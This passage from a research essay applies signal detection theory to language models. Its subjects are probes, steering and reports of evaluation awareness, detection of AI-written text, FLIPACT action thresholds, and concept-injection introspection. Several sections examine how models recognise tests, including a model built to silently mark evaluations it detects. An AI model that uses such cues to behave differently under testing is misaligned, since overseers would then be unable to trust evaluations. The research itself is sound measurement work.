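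The researchers then ran five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for 120 configurations. In the 90 that used meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93), and it was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Some relation like this was inevitable, because the margins determine the answers. The AUROC of each model's margins is more informative. It varied two to eight times less than the model's accuracy, so the wording of the prompt mostly moved the threshold.

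The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters as labels, and the margins reversed for some of the larger models. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its AUROC fell to 0.03 (a d' of about −2.7) with one order of the options. The model had separated the cases almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Choosing a new threshold left its accuracy at about 50%.

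In another task, Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a short series of moves on a grid ended at a stated point. The larger problem here was weak readout. The probe's AUROC was 0.704 (d' = 0.76), while the margin's was 0.587 (d' = 0.31). Even the best threshold on the margin would give an accuracy of only about 56%. On longer series, both AUROCs were close to chance, so there was little information for the readout to lose.

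The same check could settle how to interpret some results on evaluation awareness. Gemma 2 27B classified only 51% of Manek's prompts correctly. An AUROC calculated from its margins would show whether the model failed to separate the two classes of prompt, or separated them but gave nearly every prompt the same answer. Assuming the second explanation, a threshold failure, would be risky because Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on artificial problems, and other judgements can fail differently.

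### Sensitivity below chance

The four commercial models in Laubrock's pilot rarely labeled AI-written chat messages as AI, but not all for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings correspond to a d' between 0.7 and 1.8, so a different threshold on them would have given better answers. But GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correspond to a d' between about −1.2 and −0.6, so changing the threshold could not have fixed its answers.

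In his main study, Laubrock had six open models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. He calculated d' for the answers from the margin between the two answer words, averaged over both orders of the options, so the position of the threshold doesn't affect d'.

| Texts | Probes (median d') | Answers, base models (d') | Answers after post-training (d') |
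|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to +0.60 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to +1.64 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The probes did far better than the models' answers on all three kinds of text. Many models also had an extreme threshold. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Anyone looking only at those answers would attribute the poor performance to the threshold and miss the low d'.

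A model can have a negative d' even if it has no correct representation of authorship to read backwards. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, the probes also had a d' of about −0.5. Some features that marked AI writing in the newspaper texts marked human writing in the chats. A model that always relied on the same features could therefore be above chance on one kind of text and below it on another. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but in these chats those features were more typical of the students who wrote the human messages.

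Reports of being tested could go wrong in the same way. A model that had learned to associate tests with short, tidy questions might rate long simulated work sessions as less test-like than real chats. Its d' would then be positive on exam benchmarks and negative on the simulations, even though the model itself had not changed.

### What post-training changes

Post-training lowered the d' of the authorship answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version on the same prompt. Two other wordings of the prompt brought the average decline to 0.29, but d' fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so the average doesn't reliably predict the change in any particular model. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change appeared during supervised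 fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Negated statements showed the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model had a d' of only 0.80, and those of the Apertus base model had a d' of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, d' rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the number of statements allowed.

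When applied to the negated statements, a probe trained on statements without "not" gave a d' of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. This suggests that the two base models may have been judging whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the negation, though Laubrock did not check this statement by statement.

He suspected that the direction of the change depended on the training data. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of true-or-false questions, but he found no requests to judge whether a text was AI-written. To test the idea, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI. The d' of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, all three d' values stayed close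 to zero.

The answers on the chats also had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model. The model had learned to use features that it already represented, and kept using them even where they led to wrong answers. This shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout, but not that the official post-training of these models did so. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the effect of that post-training.

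Laubrock also measured how strongly the models reacted to a stated base rate. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models underreacted, shifting by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models overreacted, shifting by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase reflects generally larger margins, since the post-trained models' margins also varied more from text to text. These models' shifts were also less uniform across texts, and an uneven shift can change how the texts are ranked as well as the threshold.

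### Probes and remarks in six open models

Several studies have compared probes with what models say about being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separated real-world tests from deployment prompts and classified current deception tests as test-like. Manek found that probes gave a stronger signal than behaviour across 11 models. A probe's AUROC did not predict how the probe signal related to behaviour in a given model family.

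Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) give the most detailed comparison, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other from an evaluator. For each layer (one of the successive stages of a model's computation), they averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction. They then used these directions to separate real chats from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

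In all six open models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, a d' of more than about 0.7. Choosing the best layer overstates the result, since the AUROC was below 0.5 at several others. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging the probe's score over the whole prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, and a threshold fitted on other benchmarks misclassified most MASK prompts. As with authorship, whether a higher score is evidence for or against a test can depend on the material. MASK prompts also differ from chats in topic and length. The paired prompts make it less likely that the probe relies on such differences, but don't rule it out.

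To measure how often models remarked on being tested, the researchers had each model respond to 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 scored the outputs from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for a model that changed its answer because it thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or 3. The models rarely mentioned being tested, although their activations separated these prompts from chats. But the researchers did not score remarks on real chats, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate for the remarks or a d' to compare with the probe's.

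Heidari and colleagues checked whether the prompts that the probe rated most test-like were also the ones that drew remarks. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, it did not exceed the highest correlation from random directions. They conclude that the probe and the remarks track different signals.

One reason to doubt this conclusion is that the AUROC compares tests with real chats, while the correlation compares tests only with other tests. If the model represented every MASK prompt as equally test-like, the probe could separate them all from chats, and the remaining differences in their scores would be noise. The scores would then have zero correlation with the remarks, even if the same evidence produced both.

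The scores also hardly varied. If a share p of outputs all have the same score above zero and the rest score zero, the rank correlation with a continuous measure can be at most √3 × √(p(1 − p)). It reaches that maximum when the probe ranks every output that scored above zero ahead of the rest.

| Model | Outputs scoring above 0 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.41 |
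| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.39 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07 |

Nemotron's correlation would have been far below 0.19 even if the probe had predicted every remark. In Qwen3-32B, suppose the probe's score correlated at 0.3 with the evidence behind the remarks, and the model made a remark only when this evidence was in its top 5.3%. Assuming bell-curve distributions, the measured correlation would be about 0.14. The best random direction reached 0.134, so the study could not have distinguished a moderate relation from none.

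Heidari and colleagues repeated the analysis with a judge that scored from 0 to 100, and the correlation was still at most 0.17. This judge scored 58 to 60% of the two Olmo reasoning models' outputs above zero, compared with 3 to 6% for the first judge, mostly because it counted any reasoning about instructions or an assigned role. Of 80 outputs that it rated highly and the first judge scored 0, only four mentioned evaluation. So although its scores varied more, they no longer measured remarks about being tested. A stronger test would include real chats and run each prompt often enough to estimate how likely it is to produce such a remark.

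### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. Activations retain many details of the text, including some that don't affect the answer, and the probe learns from labelled examples which to pick out. On Laubrock's chat messages, a classifier using only word frequencies had a d' of 1.73, higher than the median probe, and a probe on the models' input, before any processing, had a d' of 1.48. Much of what the probes on later layers found was therefore already available in the words.

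Villuri and colleagues found the same problem in their logic task. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises and still had 0.817 without them, when it was impossible to judge whether the conclusion followed. The probe was partly detecting whether the conclusion sounded plausible. If the probe d' is high and the answer d' is low, the model may therefore never have made the judgement that the probe seems to reveal.

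Interventions give better evidence because they test how changing the activations affects the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Heidari and colleagues steered four models on MASK prompts in the direction their probes associated with evaluation. The average score for remarks was below 0.1 without steering. With steering, it rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and at some settings the model returned nothing.

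So the direction can affect what models write about being tested, despite the low correlations, but this doesn't establish that it normally does. At the strongest settings, the added vector was about as long as an average activation, which may have put the model far outside its usual range. The direction also came from prompts that mentioned an evaluator, so steering may only have introduced the subject. Because the researchers steered only on tests, the higher scores can't show whether the models became better at recognising tests or just readier to mention them.

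Steering can also repeat what the answers already show. In six of 17 trials on authorship, Laubrock found that pushing a text's activations towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human", beyond the effect of most control directions. He treats this as a consistency check rather than direct evidence of reversed reading, because he applied the push where the model produces its answer, along the average difference between AI and human texts. If the answer depends roughly linearly on those activations, the push has to reproduce the negative d' of the original answers.

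Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run or another version of the model. Laubrock used it to find where supervised fine-tuning had changed the authorship judgement. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model's answers had a d' of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version's had a d' of −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, he replaced the fine-tuned model's activations for the words of the summary with the base model's, and d' stayed near zero, at −0.11. When he instead replaced the activations for everything after the summary (the question and the answer cue), d' rose to 0.41.

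At that depth, the difference between the two versions lay in the activations for the question and answer cue, not those for the text. This supports the idea that fine-tuning changed the readout. In Apertus, however, the activations for the text carried part of the difference in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, the layer 12 activations for the statement alone carried 82% of the improvement on negated statements. Fine-tuning had changed both how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement and how it turned that representation into an answer.

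Patching shows where a difference lies at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. The combined models can also behave unlike either original. When the Apertus base model received the fine-tuned model's activations for the question and answer cue, its d' fell to −0.42, well below the fine-tuned model's.

Neither Laubrock nor Heidari and colleagues used patching on reports of being tested. Probes for recognition of a test are also hard to check, because a model that recognises a test and never mentions it leaves nothing in its text to compare with the probe. To supply the missing label, Donnelly and colleagues designed a model to add a marker to its response only when it recognised an evaluation, and every time it did, without mentioning the evaluation in words. The marker has no prior connection with testing, so a judge that reads only the text can't recognise it as a remark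 about testing, but researchers can compare it with a probe's score on each transcript. A probe that passed this check could still fail on ordinary models, because the training that links recognition to a marker may also make the recognition easier to decode.

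## Experiments that shift the criterion

Any pair of hit and false-alarm rates strictly between 0 and 1 yields a sensitivity (d') and a criterion (c), whatever process produced the rates. A single pair therefore can't show that sensitivity and criterion are separable in a language model. An experiment can show this by testing whether an instruction, a payoff or a stated base rate shifts the criterion without changing d', and whether better evidence raises d', as signal detection theory predicts.

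Changing the evidence can change c even when the threshold stays fixed, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. Suppose model A from earlier (d' = 1, c = 0) is given tests with clearer cues, which raise their average evidence by one unit. If A keeps the same threshold, its false-alarm rate stays at 31% and its hit rate rises from 69% to 93%. d' doubles to 2, but c falls to −0.5 because the midpoint has moved. The sign of a fixed threshold is therefore an unchanged false-alarm rate on the same deployment transcripts, not an unchanged c.

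When Laubrock gave models base rates, their answers about authorship shifted, but by the wrong amount and, after post-training, unevenly across texts. The other experiments relevant to the prediction also study judgements other than whether a transcript is a test.

### Deciding whether to act

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called FLIPACT to measure how readily a model recommends an action. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model must judge whether using the tool would be wise. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. Pairing each tool with each room gives four questions that all need the same background knowledge.

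The state of the room is a whole number v, the goal is 0, and the tool moves v by one to three steps in one direction. The evidence score for acting, ΔU, is the room's distance from the goal before the tool is used minus its distance afterward. If the dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, the room ends at 0 and ΔU is +2. If the dehumidifier removes 3 instead, the room ends at −5 and ΔU is −3. The right answer is yes whenever ΔU is above zero.

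The researchers put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The slope a corresponds to sensitivity, and the criterion τ is the evidence score at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a = 0.5 and τ = +2 would say yes to half of the questions with a score of +2, 38% of those with +1 and 12% of those with −2. Because the boundary between right and wrong answers is zero for every model, a positive τ means the same thing for all of them, unlike a c that depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark.

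Sensitivity varied across models as expected of an ability. It generally rose with size within a model family, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to 0.58 with 32 billion. Across 18 models, it correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, and at about zero on the fourth.

The criterion, τ, was positive in 18 of the 21 models for which the researchers could determine it, so most models recommended acting less often than the rule did. It did not follow model size across families. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. Within some families τ moved towards zero as models grew, but part of that shift came from higher d' rather than a change in c. Dong and colleagues found that τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d', so a model with c = 0.5 would have a τ of 2.2 if its d' were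 0.7 and 1.1 if its d' were 1.4.

The fitted curve is also smoother than the behaviour it summarises. These are the median shares of yes answers among the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rates change sharply only between −1 and 0 and are nearly flat on either side. The models responded to whether a tool's effect was in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much it helped. For nine models, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The researchers therefore use τ only for its sign and to rank models.

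FLIPACT does not measure whether models recognise tests, and a model's τ does not indicate how readily it would report one. Even on the other benchmarks about acting, τ did not reliably predict c. Their correlation was close to zero on When2Call and QuestBench, weak on When2Tool, and 0.51 on BFCL, where three models accounted for most of it. Only the method, in particular the matched questions and the check described next, applies to reports of being tested.

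### A threshold or a liking for "No"

A model that answers "No" to most questions like "Is using the tool a wise choice?" may require strong evidence before it recommends acting, or it may just favour the word "No". To distinguish these explanations, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions in three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the person should act.

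A high threshold for acting makes a model conservative in both wordings, while a bias toward answering "No" makes it look conservative in the original wording and permissive in the reversed one. If the threshold is τ_d and the bias is b, the measured criterion is τ_d + b in the original wording and τ_d − b in the reversed one. Half the sum of these two values is therefore the threshold, and half their difference is the bias.

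| Model | Original τ | Reversed τ | Threshold (τ_d) | Liking for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models said "No" to most questions, whichever way the questions were worded. All four had a b between +3 and +4 and a threshold within one unit of zero. The other twelve models stayed conservative after the correction. They include Qwen3-14B, which looks as reluctant to act as GLM-4-32B when only the original wording is used. Some of the twelve, including phi-4, said "Yes" to a minority of the questions that asked whether the action was wise and to at least three quarters of those that asked whether it was unwise or a mistake.

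The method assumes that reversing a question changes only which word means "act". But some models handle negation badly, as Laubrock's statements about cities showed, so the reversed wording could lower their sensitivity, which would also change τ. If it halved a model's d' and left c alone, τ might go from +2 to +4, and the calculation would give a b of −1 even if the model had no word preference. The small negative values in phi-4 and several other models could have arisen this way. A drop in sensitivity can't explain the result for GLM-4-32B, whose τ changed sign.

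This matters for reports of being tested because researchers usually ask the question in only one direction, such as "Is this a test?" A model that answers "no" to that question for 90% of transcripts might also answer "no" to "Is this real use?" for 90% of them.

### Moving the threshold from inside

Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion by steering. They fitted a direction that separated a model's own "Yes" answers from its "No" answers, then added it to the activations while the model worked on When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark. The criterion, c, moved towards acting in all five models in the main comparison. In gemma-2-9b, c fell from +0.78 to +0.59, and in Mistral-Small it fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points.

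The researchers selected for this apparently clean separation. For each model, they considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, then chose the one with the lowest c. On two of four further benchmarks, no strength met this condition for Mistral-Small. The result shows that one can often find a steering strength that mostly shifts the criterion, but it doesn't show that shifting the criterion through steering generally leaves d' unchanged.

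They then made the change permanent by distillation, training four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies. For comparison, they separately trained the same models on the correct answers. The table shows results on questions not used in training.

| Model | a at first | a, distilled | a, correct answers | τ at first | τ, distilled | τ, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
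| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved τ a long way without a significant change in a. The data rule out a shift in a of more than 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models, and Mistral-Small's estimate fell by more than a quarter. The better evidence comes from the five other benchmarks where the researchers could compute an AUROC from the answer probabilities. For every model, the AUROC on all five stayed within 0.02 of its value before distillation.

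Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, compared with one to five for distillation. It changed both sensitivity and the criterion, so the two kinds of intervention were not exact counterparts. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

On FLIPACT, most of the distilled shift changed direction when the wording was reversed, which means the models had mainly become more likely to answer "Yes" regardless of what it meant. To see whether anything else had changed, the researchers trained other copies to imitate a model with a constant bonus for "Yes", and tested two pairs of models on benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. The models distilled from steered copies moved further towards acting than those trained on the bonus. But their c fell by only 0.04 to 0.21, so little of the shift was independent of the word "Yes".

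Letting models reason before answering raised sensitivity (a) in those with up to 4 billion parameters. In several larger models, it left a about the same and lowered the criterion (τ) by about one unit. If the larger models' pattern also held for reports of being tested, a reasoning model might report more tests than its non-reasoning version without being any better at recognising them.

### Temperature is not a threshold

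A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. The model divides the score of every possible next word by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. Changing the temperature resembles changing a threshold, since it seems to change how the model responds without changing what it knows. Cacioli preregistered this hypothesis and tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

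Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. If temperature moved only the threshold, c would change and the AUROC would stay the same. Both changed for every model on both sets of questions. From the lowest temperature to the highest, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while c rose from about −2.9 at its lowest to about −1.4 at its highest.

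The models had not become more knowledgeable. In one model, the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as the AUROC rose. Temperature changes which answer a model gives, so the trials at one temperature differ from those at another. At higher temperatures, a model gives improbable answers more often, and these are more likely to be wrong and easier to identify by their low probability. It is as if changing the payoffs in a hearing experiment also changed the tones.

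The c in this study should also be interpreted cautiously, because the models never said whether they thought an answer was right. Cacioli set cut-offs on the log-probabilities and kept them fixed across temperatures, so the change in c shows that the probabilities moved relative to those cut-offs. He also tested system prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answering. They produced no graded shift in c, and the conservative prompt made two models refuse 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions and slightly lowered their sensitivity. This test is weak evidence about the effect of instructions, because an instruction might change what a model reports without changing the log-probabilities of its answers.

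Temperature doesn't act as a threshold even when a model only has to say "yes" or "no" about a fixed transcript. The probability of "yes" is σ(m/T), where m is the margin of "yes" over "no" and T is the temperature. This probability is above one half exactly when m is positive, whatever T is, and raising T only moves it closer to one half. Suppose a model's margin is −1 on tests and −5 on real use. At T = 1 it says "yes" to 27% of tests and 0.7% of real cases, for a d' of 1.9 and a c of 1.5. At T = 2 the rates are 38% and 8%, and d' falls to 1.1 and c to 0.9. Added randomness alone causes both drops, which could be misread as the model becoming less sensitive and less reluctant to say "yes".

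### When one curve is wider than the other

The formulas for d' and c assume that both bell curves have the same width. One can check this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for several thresholds, which gives what psychologists call a z-ROC. If the deployment curve has a spread of one unit, the tests' curve has a spread of w, and their centres are m units apart, then

z(H) = m/w + z(FA)/w

The points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/w, which is 1 when the widths are equal. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence for correct answers was 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for incorrect ones. People in memory experiments typically have a slope of about 0.8. Cacioli's explanation is that models know some facts very well and others barely, so the probabilities of their correct answers vary widely. The evidence from tests could also vary widely, since some tests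 are crude and others subtle. But real use varies too, so the slope for reports of being tested could be above or below 1.

When the two curves differ in width, d' depends on the threshold. Suppose the tests' curve is twice as wide as the deployment curve and centred two units above it.

| Threshold above the deployment centre | H | FA | d' from the usual formula | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
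| 1 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.13% | 2.5 | +1.75 |

All four rows describe the same pair of curves, with an AUROC of 0.81. But calculating d' separately from each row would make the strictest observer seem far more sensitive than the others. Unprompted remarks about being tested often have a high threshold, and prompted reports usually have a lower one, so the difference in threshold alone could produce a difference in d' between them.

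Dong and colleagues found that distillation raised Qwen3-8B's d' by 0.72 on QuestBench, where the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to be solved, but left its AUROC unchanged. Before distillation, the slope of the model's z-ROC was 1.42. With that slope, shifting the threshold alone raises d' by 2 × (1.42 − 1)/(1.42 + 1) for each unit that c falls. The model's c fell by 1.97, which predicts a rise of 0.68, so the threshold shift accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain in sensitivity.

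A measure called d_a corrects for unequal widths. With a slope of s,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

This measure is 1.26 in every row of the table above. To use it, researchers need to know the slope, which they can't estimate from one pair of rates. They need several points on the curve, from graded ratings or from an experiment that moves the threshold.

The correction works only if the curves are bell-shaped. If they are, d_a and AUROC must rank models in the same order, but in Cacioli's data they do not. At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B had a higher d_a than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39) but a lower AUROC (0.71 against 0.77). He advises caution about Mistral's d_a, which fell to roughly 1.5 when he grouped the data differently. His conclusion that Mistral discriminated better and had the laxer threshold is therefore based on the less reliable of the two measures.

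### Signals that the experimenter planted

In concept injection, the researcher controls exactly what differs between trials, unlike in comparisons of tests with real use. On some trials, the researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects an "injected thought". On the other trials, the text is the same but nothing is added. The injected vector serves much like the tone in a hearing experiment, so the researcher can measure hit and false-alarm rates for the model's reports about its own state.

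Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran such trials with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model. The base model claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, a d' of about zero. The post-trained version made no false claims and still detected some injections. Shifting the base model's threshold could not produce this result, so post-training must have changed how well the answers discriminate. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training to imitate example answers did not produce discrimination, which first appeared after later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

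The researchers also tried something close to a base-rate manipulation. In their usual prompt, they told the model that half of all trials contained an injection. In a sceptical version, they told it that 20% did and that it should be conservative, while the true share stayed at half. With both prompts, the model detected injections at a moderate rate and gave no false positives. This can't show whether d' stayed the same, because the false-alarm rate was already zero and couldn't fall, and because the sceptical prompt changed both the stated share and the instruction.

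In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found no false positives in 30 trials without an injection for Qwen3-235B and none in 50 for Llama 3.1 405B. Those results are compatible with true false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6%. Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer injected. The highest detection rate is clearly above any plausible false-positive rate, but the lowest isn't.

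The same problem affects the most striking result in the Gemma study. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that drives the model's refusals of harmful requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%, giving a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.55. If the original false-positive rate was 0.1%, d' was already about 1.8 and the intervention only lowered the threshold. If it was 1%, d' started at 1.1, so sensitivity rose as well. Macar and colleagues describe the ability as underelicited, meaning the model can do more than it normally shows, which fits a pure shift in threshold.

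The researchers also found features inside the model, which they call gates, that seem to hold a default answer of "No". The gates are active when there is no injection, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers set the gates back to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. A default "No" that evidence has to overcome closely resembles a criterion, but the gates also respond to the injection, so they carry the signal as well as set how much of it the model needs to answer "Yes".

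### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer uses the same threshold on both kinds of trial. An injection might break that assumption by making the model more inclined to say "yes" to any question. Suppose a model falsely reports an injection on 1% of ordinary trials, and an injection raises that inclination by two units. The model will then report 37% of injections, which gives an apparent d' of 2, even though it has no information about them.

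Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much an injection raised the margin of "Yes" over "No", both when they asked about injected thoughts and when they asked questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

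Larger models don't show such a simple bias. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, added concepts to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an opening exchange and removed them before asking about them. With a short explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, the figures were 0.8% and 39.9%. The researchers compared this with several kinds of control question:

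- **Factual questions** with an obvious answer moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.
- **Matters of opinion**, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8.0 points.
- **Confusing questions**, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the question about injection.

The factual questions are a weaker control than they appear. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to a factual question starts at 0.001%, the same increase in odds brings it to only 0.08%, so a general bias of the same strength would have gone unnoticed. Comparing margins, as Hahami and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Lederman and Mahowald made a similar comparison in their larger models and found that injections lowered the odds of "yes" to simple questions, which is much better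 evidence against a general bias.

But a model can also have a bias towards "yes" that appears only with certain prompts. Lederman and Mahowald kept the story about injected thoughts and changed the question. When the injection was at any of many layers, models said yes as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen3-235B claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It still said yes more often to the original question at that setting, so these biases account for some of the raw detection rate, but not all of it.

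The remaining discrimination may be quite unspecific. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often recover the concept from the model's later layers, but they accept that this may show only that the injected concept persisted. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matching changes to the text. A model that reports an injection may therefore have detected an anomaly of some kind, not an injection specifically.

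The document's effect is a problem for the two-part account, because the document should have moved only the threshold but seems to have changed sensitivity, perhaps by helping the model interpret the question. If we treat the probabilities as rates, d' was about 0.1 without the document and 2.1 with it. Unequal widths are unlikely to explain this difference, because the evidence would have to vary only a fifth as much on injected trials as on the others. The effect was also inconsistent, since the same document lowered the balanced accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

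Hahami and colleagues recommend questions that a bias towards "yes" can't affect. They injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was in. At the best injection layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama chose correctly about 88% of the time, against 20% by chance. A model of the same size had shown no sensitivity in its yes-or-no answers.

Like injections, a long simulation full of audits and monitors might make a model more likely to say "yes" to many questions, including whether it is being tested. False-alarm rates from ordinary use would not reveal this bias, because it would arise only in the tests. Researchers can check for it by asking a question whose true answer is no about the same transcripts, then comparing its change in margin with that of the question about being tested.

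### A design for reports of being tested

An experiment on reports of being tested could combine these methods, starting from matched transcripts such as the UK institute's real coding sessions and their simulated re-enactments. To vary the evidence, researchers could add obvious flaws to some simulations, such as tools that give contradictory replies. They can't use a rule to measure how test-like a transcript is, but they can count the flaws they added and fit a curve like FLIPACT's to that count.

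Every transcript would then appear under several stated base rates, so that the statement carried no information about any one of them. The shares should be moderate, because the false-alarm rate of a model that believed tests were rare would be too low to measure well. These are the results to expect from a model that uses the stated share perfectly and otherwise keeps its threshold:

| Condition | H | FA | d' | c |
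|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that 50% are tests | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Told that 30% are tests | 36% | 9% | 1.0 | +0.85 |
| Told that 70% are tests | 91% | 64% | 1.0 | −0.85 |
| Told 50%, with clearer flaws in the tests | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

A real model will probably shift by some other amount, as Laubrock's did. That would still be consistent with the two-part account, as long as the points lie on one ROC curve. Researchers could also put labelled examples in the prompt and vary the share of tests among them independently of the stated share, to see whether a model adjusts to the stated share or to the examples.

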